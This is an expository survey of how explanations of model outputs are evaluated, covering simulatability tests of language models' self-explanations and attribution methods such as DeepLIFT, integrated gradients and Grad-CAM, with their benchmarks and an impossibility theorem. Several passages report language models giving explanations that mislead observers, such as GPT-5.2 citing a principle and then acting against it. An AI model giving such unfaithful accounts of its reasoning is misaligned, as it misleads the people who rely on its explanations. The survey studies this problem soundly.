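If an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, the increase is 0.06 out of a possible 0.20, so the gain is 0.30. The same increase from a baseline of 0.60 would be a gain of only 0.15. A gain of 1 means the observer predicts every output correctly with the explanation, 0 means the explanation makes no difference to accuracy, and a negative gain means it misleads the observer more often than it helps.

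The score becomes unstable when the baseline is very high. If an observer is right 98% of the time without an explanation and 97% with one, the gain is −0.50, even though accuracy fell by only one percentage point. Both accuracies are therefore worth reporting along with the gain.

### Language models that explain their own answers

Mayne and colleagues used this score to test the self-explanations of 18 language models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven tabular datasets. The datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing, and moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. Most questions described one person and asked for a yes-or-no judgment. The counterfactual was usually another real record from the same dataset that differed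 in at most two features.

Five language models, four of them also among the 18, served as predictors. Each saw the original question, the target model's answer and the counterfactual question, and predicted how the target model would answer the counterfactual question, with and without seeing the target model's explanation.

Explanations from all 18 models made predictors more accurate. The normalized gain ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model, where predictors' accuracy rose from 65.7% to 69.5%, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, where it rose from 70.4% to 81.2%. Larger Qwen models had higher gains, but there was no clear trend among the commercial models. The gain was 34.7% for GPT-5.2 and 28.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

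The gains behind these averages differ widely by subject. The gain was 42.8% on the diabetes data but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from every Gemma model made the predictions worse. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%.

Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a language model may answer the same question differently on different runs. By sampling many answers from two of the models, the researchers calculated that a perfect predictor could have achieved gains of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35% for each, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

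#### Does a model know something special about itself?

A convincing explanation from any source might help a predictor by pointing out what matters in the question. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The self-explanations helped more for all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain.

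In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's mentioned a low salary, a junior position, age and education. When the researchers switched to an employee with more education and a longer tenure, the two models disagreed. All five predictors got the model's answer right when they had its own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

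The researchers conclude that models have privileged knowledge of their own decisions. Self-explanations had a consistent advantage, but explanations from other model families achieved 88% to 95% of the same gain. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 31.7% with explanations from other families and 35.9% with self-explanations. Much of what the predictors learned was therefore available to an outsider who had only the question and the answer.

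Part of the benefit may also come from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the answer to change when it doesn't. Without an explanation, they made this mistake in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, compared with 12% to 20% with one. An explanation might reduce such errors just by making the original answer seem more certain, even if it gave the wrong reason.

#### Explanations that mislead every predictor

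In 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the target model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

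The measure doesn't require predictors to have been right before they read the explanation, so it includes some cases they would have got wrong anyway. Even so, the GPT-5.2 example is a clear failure, because the model gave the opposite of the answer its stated principle implies. Someone who relied on that explanation would be misled, despite an average gain of 30%.

Explanations helped more when the target model reported high confidence in its answer. Averaged over all the target models, they improved prediction accuracy by 11.9 percentage points for high-confidence answers and by 4.5 points for low-confidence ones. But the high-confidence answers were correct less often (57%, compared with 68%).

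### The choice of counterfactuals

Every simulation test depends on which changes the researchers make. If they change one feature at a time, they may miss interactions such as the one between the two findings in the earlier example. Inserting random words may produce nonsense that no user would enter. If they change too much, the observer needs to know facts that the explanation could not reasonably include.

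Mayne and colleagues illustrate the last problem with an example from earlier work. A model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the observer has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which is unrelated to whether the first explanation was faithful. In their own tests, the gain fell steadily as they allowed more features to differ.

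Using real records avoids nonsensical patients, but it makes correlated features harder to separate. The earlier model, for example, uses finding *a* and ignores finding *b*. If every real patient has both findings or neither, an explanation that attributed the output to *b* alone would still let an observer predict the output for all of them. Exposing the mistake would require an artificial patient, such as one with *b* but not *a*. Realistic counterfactuals are therefore better for testing whether an explanation helps with the cases users will meet, but artificial ones are sometimes needed to test whether it identifies the right cause.

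The gain also depends on the kind of question. When Mayne and colleagues switched to questions about social stereotypes, with counterfactuals written by a language model, the gain fell from 35.6% on the main datasets to 9.4% for Qwen3-32B, and from 34.9% to 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B.

A training experiment shows how much a result can depend on the choice of counterfactual questions. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded language models for written reasoning that helped a second model predict their answers to counterfactual questions. In one version, they planted a cue in the original question, such as a professor's opinion, and removed it to create the counterfactual. Training improved the score by 35 points. In the other version, a language model wrote varied follow-up questions, such as asking about the least instead of the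 most. The same method improved accuracy by only 2 points.

The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the score for planted cues balances missed cues against false alarms, while the score for varied questions is ordinary accuracy. Hase and Potts also made the varied questions harder by keeping only those where the predictor and the target model disagreed about the right answer. A more basic difference is that the reasoning only has to reveal whether a planted cue changed the answer, whereas for varied questions it has to convey how the model thinks about the subject. The training didn't even carry over from cues that argued for an answer to cues that argued against one.

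### When the observer can do the task alone

Using language models as observers makes large tests practical, but the models may have too much prior knowledge of the subject. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tested four language models as stand-ins for people by having them predict the outputs of text classifiers on tasks such as sorting biographies by profession and film reviews by sentiment. The study compared three kinds of explanation: word attributions, written reasons, and lists of concepts found in the classifier's activations.

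On several datasets, the stand-ins scored above 0.7 with no explanation. They were given only a description of the task and the class names, with no examples of the classifier's output. The study chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A stand-in that always gave the true label would score 0.5, so to reach 0.7 it had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Presumably the language model often got the same texts wrong as the classifier did.

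Explanations added little to this. The gains were statistically significant for most of the stand-ins, but one of the four models showed the reverse pattern. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed academic words as evidence against that class. Both sets of explanations led to the same average score, 0.712. Explicitly telling the stand-in to reproduce the classifier's outputs, even when its own answers would differ, generally lowered its scores.

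The study suggests that the stand-ins mostly classified the texts themselves and paid little attention to the explanations. It doesn't claim to have proved this, since the explanations might also have contained little useful information. However, the clearest gains came when the stand-ins had to distinguish similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, and could not easily do so without help, which fits this interpretation well.

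Hiding the names of the classes, an obvious remedy, rewards explanations for giving away the labels. If the stand-in has to choose between "Class 0" and "Class 1", it can't answer until the examples or explanations reveal what those labels mean. The study added a deliberately empty method, which explained each output by naming the predicted class. Naming "surgeon" doesn't explain why a classifier chose it, but it reveals what "Class 0" stands for. The empty method beat all the other concept-based methods.

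The paper recommends five controls:

- Include a large share of cases that the target model gets wrong, since these distinguish predicting the model from doing its task.
- Test an empty explanation that only leaks the label, and distrust any ranking in which it wins.
- Use several language models as observers, prefer the more capable ones, and report their results separately.
- Repeat the test with enough different samples to get stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.
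- Choose new or difficult tasks that the observer cannot solve from what it already knows.

The experiments used stand-ins with at most 15 billion parameters and no written reasoning. Larger models may make better use of explanations, but they also have more knowledge of their own, so explanations may help them less. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash was the best predictor without explanations, at 79.4%, and improved by 4.8 points with them. Qwen3-32B started at 65.0% and improved by 11.9 points.

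Other features of their study make the results less vulnerable to these problems. They subtracted the score without an explanation and used five predictors. The predictors already knew the target model's original answer, so leaking it in an explanation could not improve their predictions. The comparison with other models' explanations is a stricter control than the empty method, because those explanations contain sensible reasons for the same answer.

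### People as observers

Explanations seem to help people predict a model's answers much less than they help language models do so. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no general-knowledge questions after seeing its answer to a related question, with and without its explanation. With the explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

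The improvement is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, and could well be due to chance. Hong and Roth acknowledge that the sample was small for detecting such effects. The volunteers' confidence rose much more, which is worrying because they had become only slightly better at predicting the model, if at all.

The result again depended on the follow-up question. Accuracy rose by six points when the follow-up added background facts, but fell by two points when GPT-3.5 had written it. Judging by the volunteers' comments, an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up, and was of little use when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation never mentioned. Some explanations misled volunteers. For example, one compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer therefore wrongly predicted that the model would call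 police work dangerous.

Language models improved far more on the wider set of questions, by about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. The judges could decline to answer for lack of information, so some of that improvement may come from guessing more often. The language model and the volunteers made the same prediction on only about 60% of the questions they both answered, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. Language models were poor substitutes for human observers, at least for this task.

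### Attributions put into words

Simulation can also be used to compare different kinds of explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared models' own written reasons with feature attributions turned into sentences. Three language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and a method based on removing parts of the passage ranked its sentences and words by their influence on each answer. A template then turned the ranking into a statement such as "the model mainly relies on the following sentences". The judge, GPT-5 mini, had to predict the model's answer to a second question about the same passage, for 1,204 pairs of questions.

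| Explanation given to the judge | Improvement in exact matches, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and its top words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most influential evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

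The ranges cover the three target models. Single words were almost useless, probably because they lacked context. Rewording the evidence to make it more fluent didn't help either, and worked much worse than a template that quoted the whole sentence.

The large improvement from step-by-step reasoning is harder to interpret. Hong and Roth gave the judge one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Reasoning by Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. About three-quarters of the improvement was therefore not specific to Llama. In one published example, the reasoning included the observation that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the second question asked when that office was founded. The judge correctly changed its prediction from a date to "no answer",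 but the reasoning already practically contained the solution.

Step-by-step reasoning does not always rank first either. In the earlier study by Hong and Roth, language-model judges did about equally well whether they saw reasoning written before the answer or reasons written after it. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen models' final explanations were more useful than their reasoning, even though the reasoning was more than five times as long. How explanation types rank on one task is therefore weak evidence of how they rank on another.

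### Predicting a model without knowing how it works

An observer can predict a model well and still be wrong about how it works. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 people and a simulated classifier. Participants saw line charts with a highlighted region that supposedly showed what the classifier had used, and predicted whether it would choose class A or class B. They had 20 practice rounds with feedback, then 20 test rounds without it. The researchers had designed the classifier's rule, so they could set how much of the highlighting was correct to 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

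Participants predicted the classifier less accurately when its explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct, so correct explanations did help. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, and prediction accuracy fell no further between 70% and 55%. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted much better than chance. When the researchers asked what pattern the classifier used, some participants described the wrong one even though their predictions had been accurate.

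These people had presumably found a cue that was correlated with the real one. An explanation can succeed for the same reason, like the one that credited finding *b* instead of *a*. A doctor who believes such an explanation will mispredict the model for any unusual patient who has one finding without the other, and will look for the fault in the wrong place if the model starts making mistakes.

A faithful description of a mechanism can also fail to help anyone predict its output. No doctor could use a complete list of a neural network's parameters to work out the next patient's score, for example. Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. This is reasonable if the explanation is short enough to read and relevant to those inputs. But an explanation that helps an observer predict the model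 isn't necessarily faithful. It may help by describing the task, correcting the observer's habits, or naming something that merely correlates with the real cause.

A high simulatability gain is good evidence that an explanation is useful for cases like those in the test. An auditor who needs to know whether a model uses race should instead change race in the input, keep everything else the same, and check whether the output changes.

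## Tracing a prediction back to its inputs

Changing one input and rerunning the model is a good way to test that input's effect on the prediction, but doing this for each of the hundreds of thousands of pixels in an X-ray is slow. For a neural network, developers can instead work backward from the output, using the network's weights and activations, to score every input in one pass or a few dozen.

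### Gradients and saturation

The simplest such score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes while the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes how to adjust a network's parameters during training, can also compute the gradients for all inputs at once. For an image, researchers usually display the size of each pixel's gradient as a heat map called a saliency map.

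A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and this can make it useless for explaining an output. Suppose a model gives a warning (y = 1) if a patient has at least one of two findings, x₁ and x₂, and no warning (y = 0) otherwise:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

ReLU, a very common step in neural networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. For a patient with both findings, the sum in the brackets is −1, so the ReLU gives 0 and y is 1. Changing either finding slightly leaves the sum negative, so the ReLU stays saturated at 0, y doesn't change, and both gradients are zero. Removing one finding entirely doesn't change y either, because the other is enough to keep the warning on. By both tests, neither finding contributed to the warning, which a doctor who asked why the model gave it would be unlikely to accept.

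Researchers often multiply each gradient by the value of its input to account for the input's size. This doesn't help when the gradient is zero, because the product is also zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) shows that the product can also jump when the input changes only slightly. For example, if a unit subtracts 10 from its input and applies a ReLU, an input of 9.99 gives an output of 0 and a score of 0. An input of 10.01 gives an output of only 0.01, but the input gets a score of 10.01 and the constant gets a score of −10.

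### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) to avoid both problems. It explains a difference: how far the output is from the output on a reference input, a neutral case that the user chooses. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on the reference and on the real input, and record the activation of every unit both times. The difference between a unit's two activations is its difference from reference, written Δ.
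2. For each step in the network, calculate a multiplier, which is the contribution of an input to the step's output, divided by the input's own difference: m(x → t) = C(x → t) / Δx. When a step only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, the multiplier is the weight. When a step passes a single number through a curve such as a ReLU, the multiplier is the difference in the output divided by the difference in the input. This is the Rescale rule.
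3. Combine the multipliers with a chain rule. To get from input xᵢ to output z through a layer of units yⱼ, multiply along each route and add the routes together: m(xᵢ → z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ → yⱼ) · m(yⱼ → z).
4. Multiply each input's overall multiplier by its difference from the reference. The result is that input's contribution.

The contributions always add up to the difference in the output, Σ C(xᵢ → t) = Δt, which Shrikumar and colleagues call summation-to-delta. A multiplier is like a gradient, but it measures the slope between two distant points instead of at one point, so it can be nonzero even when the function is flat around the real input.

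For the warning model, take a patient with neither finding as the reference:

| Step | Reference (0, 0) | Patient (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 − x₁ − x₂ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| r = ReLU(s) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y = 1 − r | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier from either finding to s is −1, its weight. The multiplier from s to r is −1 divided by −2, or 0.5, and the multiplier from r to y is −1. The product of the three is 0.5. Each finding differs from the reference by 1, so each contributes 0.5, and together they account for the whole difference of 1 between no warning and a warning.

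The result depends on the reference. Suppose the doctor compares the same patient with one who has only x₁, so the reference is (1, 0). Then s goes from 0 to −1, but r is 0 and y is 1 in both cases. Since the output doesn't change, both findings get zero. Both answers are valid, because the two findings together explain why this patient gets a warning and a healthy one doesn't, while the second finding makes no difference to a patient who already has the first. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to decide what they want to measure differences against, and suggest that several references are sometimes better than one. They used a blank image as the reference for handwritten digits, and for DNA they used either the typical frequency of each letter or shuffled copies of the sequence.

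The Rescale rule can give all the credit to one input when the output depends on both. If a network outputs the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs are 1 and 3 with a reference of zero for both, the rule gives all the credit to the 1. But the output would have been zero if the second input had been zero instead of 3. Shrikumar and colleagues added another rule, RevealCancel, to address this. It separates the positive and negative influences on each unit and averages the effect of adding each one before and after the other. This applies the idea behind Shapley values inside the network, and in the example it gives each input 0.5. However, RevealCancel may credit small fluctuations that a unit's threshold would otherwise have filtered out.

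### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, also start from a reference, but they add up ordinary gradients on the way from it to the real input. For input x and reference x′, the score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the real input. In the warning model, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through points (α, α). Each gradient is 1 for the first half of the path, while 1 − 2α is positive, and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, so each finding again gets 0.5. From the reference (1, 0), the gradients are zero all the way and so are the scores.

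The scores should add up to F(x) − F(x′), so users can also check the arithmetic. A computer approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that using 20 to 300 points along the path usually brought the total within 5% of the correct figure. A translation network needed 100 to 1,000 points.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a reference that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image. The integrated gradients formula multiplies the integral for each pixel by the difference between that pixel and the reference. With a black reference, this difference is zero for black pixels, so they get no credit, however much they affected the prediction. On a chest X-ray, where a dark patch can be a sign of a collapsed lung, that could hide the most important region.

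Sundararajan and colleagues prefer integrated gradients to DeepLIFT because DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Their example is a pair of small networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two versions, f and g, give identical outputs for every input. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a reference of zero, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for f, but 2 and −1 for g. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. An explanation of how the output depends on the inputs shouldn't change with the version the developer built.

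This argument rests on axioms, properties that any good attribution method should have, and the original paper claimed that only integrated gradients satisfied all of its axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers had found counterexamples to this claim, and it gives four sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of attribution methods. But axioms can't show that the scores answer a user's question. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that the usual axioms tend to make methods produce similar scores, so two methods may agree only because they share axioms.

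The method has found faults in networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, and saw that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, the method gave several atoms in a molecule identical scores even though they had different neighbors. A flaw in the network's design had kept information about neighboring atoms from mixing properly.

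### Relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and passes it backward one layer at a time. It divides each unit's share among the units that feed into it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed, so the total stays the same. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the original rules were equivalent, apart from scale, to multiplying each gradient by its input, and so had the same problem with saturation. Later versions use different rules for different layers.

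Grad-CAM works on image networks that slide small pattern detectors across the picture. The last layer of detectors produces a stack of coarse maps, each showing where one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each map by how strongly the score for the predicted class depends on it, then adds the maps into one heat map. According to *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021), researchers usually choose the last layer because they expect it to offer the best compromise between meaningful patterns and precise locations. The heat map still shows a blurry patch instead of a sharp outline.

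Guided Backprop produces much sharper pictures. It computes gradients but discards any negative values as they pass back through a ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map to get a picture that is both sharp and specific to one class.

### Randomizing the network

An edge detector can produce a sharp, persuasive picture of the object in a photo without any information about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They computed a map for a trained network, replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and computed the map again. They continued layer by layer toward the input until they had replaced all the learned weights. In another test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorize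 the training images, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

When the network's weights were randomized, plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed a great deal, as they should. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even though the network could no longer recognize anything. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomized, but which pixels counted for and against the prediction changed almost at once. The outline remained because the formula multiplies by the input, which leaves the picture itself visible in the result.

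Later work weakened the case against Guided Backprop. The original test used images with a single object, usually in the center. Even an untrained network may respond mostly to that object, so the maps before and after randomization should look alike. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, put two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a particular group. Guided Backprop passed this test because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one.

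Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found further problems with the test. Maps score better on the test the more they change, and the paper proves that no map changes more than pure noise on the usual measure of similarity. Plain gradients are noisy, which may partly explain why they did so well. Randomizing the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact, so if the lower layers don't respond to the grass in a photo, a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomization. In some networks, connections that skip layers carried so much of the signal past a randomized layer that the scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones.

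If a method's explanations don't change under any randomization, the method is not describing the network. But the size of the change is a poor way to rank methods.

### Deleting the top-ranked features

Ablation tests are more direct. Researchers usually delete the top-ranked inputs a few at a time and plot the output, and the best explanation is the one that produces the steepest drop. Shrikumar and colleagues used a version of this test on handwritten digits, erasing up to 20% of the pixels to turn an 8 into a 3 or a 6. They chose the pixels that mattered more for the 8 than for the target digit. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did best. Integrated gradients did no better than gradients multiplied by the input, so saturation was probably rare in that network.

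A digit with part of it erased looks like another digit, but a photo with part of it grayed out usually looks like nothing a camera would produce, and a network may fail on it for that reason. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018), a network classified 76.68% of ordinary photos correctly, but only 0.5% after a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with the average color. A network trained from scratch on photos damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed was therefore still there, and the first network had failed largely because the damaged photos were unfamiliar.

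*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods on deletion tests also depends heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels, such as a fixed color, noise or a realistic filling. The same is true of insertion tests, which start from an empty image and add the top-ranked pixels back. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, finds that results also vary with the size of the deleted patches and with whether researchers track the score for the predicted class or the correct one. A developer could therefore choose settings that favor a particular method.

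### Deleting and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as the remedy. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image with one attribution method, replaced the top 10% with the average color, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. They repeated this with larger deletions, up to 90%, and trained five networks each time. They tested 18 methods on three sets of photos. Because the training and test images had the same kind of damage, any loss of accuracy had to come from lost information.

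Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than choosing pixels at random, though they had seemed to work without retraining. Two variants did far better than random. Both compute the scores for 15 noisy copies of the image, then one averages the squares of the scores and the other takes their variance. Averaging the scores without squaring them, a popular way to make heat maps look cleaner, didn't help.

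An artificial test with 16 features, only four of them informative, shows why retraining can be worth the extra computation. Hooker and colleagues deliberately ranked the features in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left.

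But retraining also produces a different network from the one that needed explaining. The earlier model uses finding *a* and ignores finding *b*, and every patient has both or neither. Deleting *a* and retraining doesn't reduce accuracy, because the new model can use *b*, so an explanation that correctly ranks *a* first fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features and argue that testing several levels of deletion will reveal it, since accuracy drops sharply once the last copy of the information is gone.

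Neighboring pixels in a photo are alike, so deleting scattered pixels leaves enough neighbors to fill the gaps, while deleting a solid patch removes everything in one place. This probably explains a result in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). When integrated gradients or Guided Backprop chose which pixels to remove from small photos, a retrained network lost no accuracy until 70% were gone. Removing Grad-CAM's smooth patches lowered accuracy much more. The researchers then blurred their own method's maps, and its score rose to match Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) confirms a persistent bias toward blurry maps and also finds it in ROAD, a newer test meant to avoid retraining by filling the gaps more realistically.

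### Planting a known cue

Researchers can avoid deletions by building a task in which they know what the network must use. Shrikumar and colleagues generated artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters and inserted short patterns that two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, bind to. The sequences were divided equally into those with both patterns, only the GATA1 pattern, only the TAL1 pattern, and neither. One network learned to detect the GATA1 pattern, the TAL1 pattern, and the presence of both.

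Guided Backprop, multiplied by the input, assigned importance to the TAL1 pattern when the task was to detect GATA1. On the task that required both patterns, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule sometimes gave TAL1 a score of zero or below. Using RevealCancel in the network's final layers corrected this. The same kind of failure occurs when a network outputs the smaller of two inputs, because the weaker pattern limits the output when both are required.

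This is the only one of the four tests with something close to a right answer, although researchers still have to assume that an accurate network uses the planted cue as intended. Its weakness is that the task is simple and the researchers choose it. Shrikumar and colleagues chose a task that required two patterns at once, which is the kind of case RevealCancel handles well. The espresso and baboon test also used a planted cue but did not require two patterns at once, and Guided Backprop did well on it.

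### When the tests disagree

Put side by side, the results don't support any overall ranking of methods:

| Method | Randomized weights | Covering patches with blur | Deleting and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Map changes | Worse than Guided Backprop | No better than random |
| Integrated gradients | Outline stays, signs change | Worse than Guided Backprop | No better than random |
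| Guided Backprop | Map barely changes | Better than gradients | No better than random |
| Relevance propagation | Poor score | Better than gradients | Not tested |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Not compared | Good on small photos |

The middle column comes from Binder and colleagues, who noticed the conflict with the randomization test and tried to explain it. These results come from image networks of 2018 to 2022, and the exact order may not hold for current models. The conflict has persisted. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that three common measures can rank the same pair of explanations differently. One measures how well the scores predict changes in the output. Sufficiency keeps only the top features and measures how much the output falls, while comprehensiveness removes those features and measures the same thing.

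Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict, as they do in the warning model. For the patient with both findings, an explanation might name only x₁. The warning stays on when x₂ is removed, so x₁ is a perfectly sufficient explanation. The warning also stays on when x₁ is removed instead, so the same explanation scores zero on comprehensiveness. Both measurements are correct, because either finding is enough for a warning.

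### The impossibility result

In the warning model, each finding gets a credit of 0.5, but removing one of them leaves the output the same. As with the fever and cough scores, you can't use a correct division of credit to predict what would happen if a finding changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024, proves that complete and linear methods can't avoid this problem.

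A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference cases. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

Even in a model with one feature, the feature's score does not show how the output would change if the feature's value changed. Suppose the reference is 0 and the patient's value is 1. Model A's output rises steadily from 0.1 at the reference to 0.5 at the patient's value. Model B's output rises from 0.1 to 0.8 at a value of 0.7, then falls to 0.5 at 1 and keeps falling. Completeness requires a score of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 in both cases. But if the patient's value goes up by 0.1, model A's output rises to 0.54 and model B's falls to 0.40.

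The theorem extends this to models with many features. For any behavior near the patient and any score, some model has both, provided two assumptions hold. First, the feature can vary within a range around the patient's value, and some of the reference cases lie outside that range. Second, the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behavior near the patient with a simple bent line further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

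So no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than guessing. Suppose that whenever raising a feature would raise such a model's output, a rule recognizes this at least 70% of the time. Then for some models whose output would fall, the rule also predicts a rise at least 70% of the time, so it guarantees no more than a weighted coin would. A score of zero also doesn't show that the model ignores the feature. The paper cites a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment.

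The theorem concerns the worst case, and networks trained on real data may be better behaved. But the paper shows that even for a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, far less flexible than a neural network, the sign of the score disagrees with the true direction between 25% and 50% of the time. The researchers also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of moving a feature up or down, or whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, but not reliably.

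On images, every method performed close to chance. This is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature, and hardly anyone needs to know what happens when a single pixel gets brighter. The results on tabular data are more worrying, because someone refused a loan wants to know whether a higher income would help.

The theorem shows that satisfying both requirements, as SHAP and integrated gradients do, doesn't help a method answer questions about what would happen if a feature changed. The scores still correctly divide up the difference from the reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* is therefore not quite right to summarize the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

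The theorem also leaves several ways to answer such questions. If the model is linear, the scores are enough. If the change is small enough, the plain gradient gives the right answer, even though it doesn't help explain why a saturated unit is on. For larger changes, the user can run the model repeatedly. By the paper's calculation, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect whether any of ten features can move the output by over 1% when they vary by 5%, with a detection rate above 90% and no false alarms. This assumes that the output never changes faster than the inputs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the approach is better suited to testing a watermark in the corner of an X-ray than the whole image.

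### Newer tests and repairs

Recent benchmarks have found that attributions carry information in some cases but not others. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 features inside a language model and compared the scores with the effect of adjusting each feature. With a linear classifier, the scores from SHAP and integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.256 with the size of the effect and almost none with its direction. The classifier's own weights correlated better with direction, at 0.410. The theorem would lead one to expect this result, although the result comes from one set-up and a correlation of 0.256 is modest.

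Whether a tracing method works can also depend on the model. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) tested eight kinds of model and eight datasets, using gradients to rank the links in networks of connected items and then deleting the top 10%. Only a few of the models had gradients that consistently picked out more important links than random choice did. A company that changes its model therefore can't assume that a heat map it has already tested will work on the new one.

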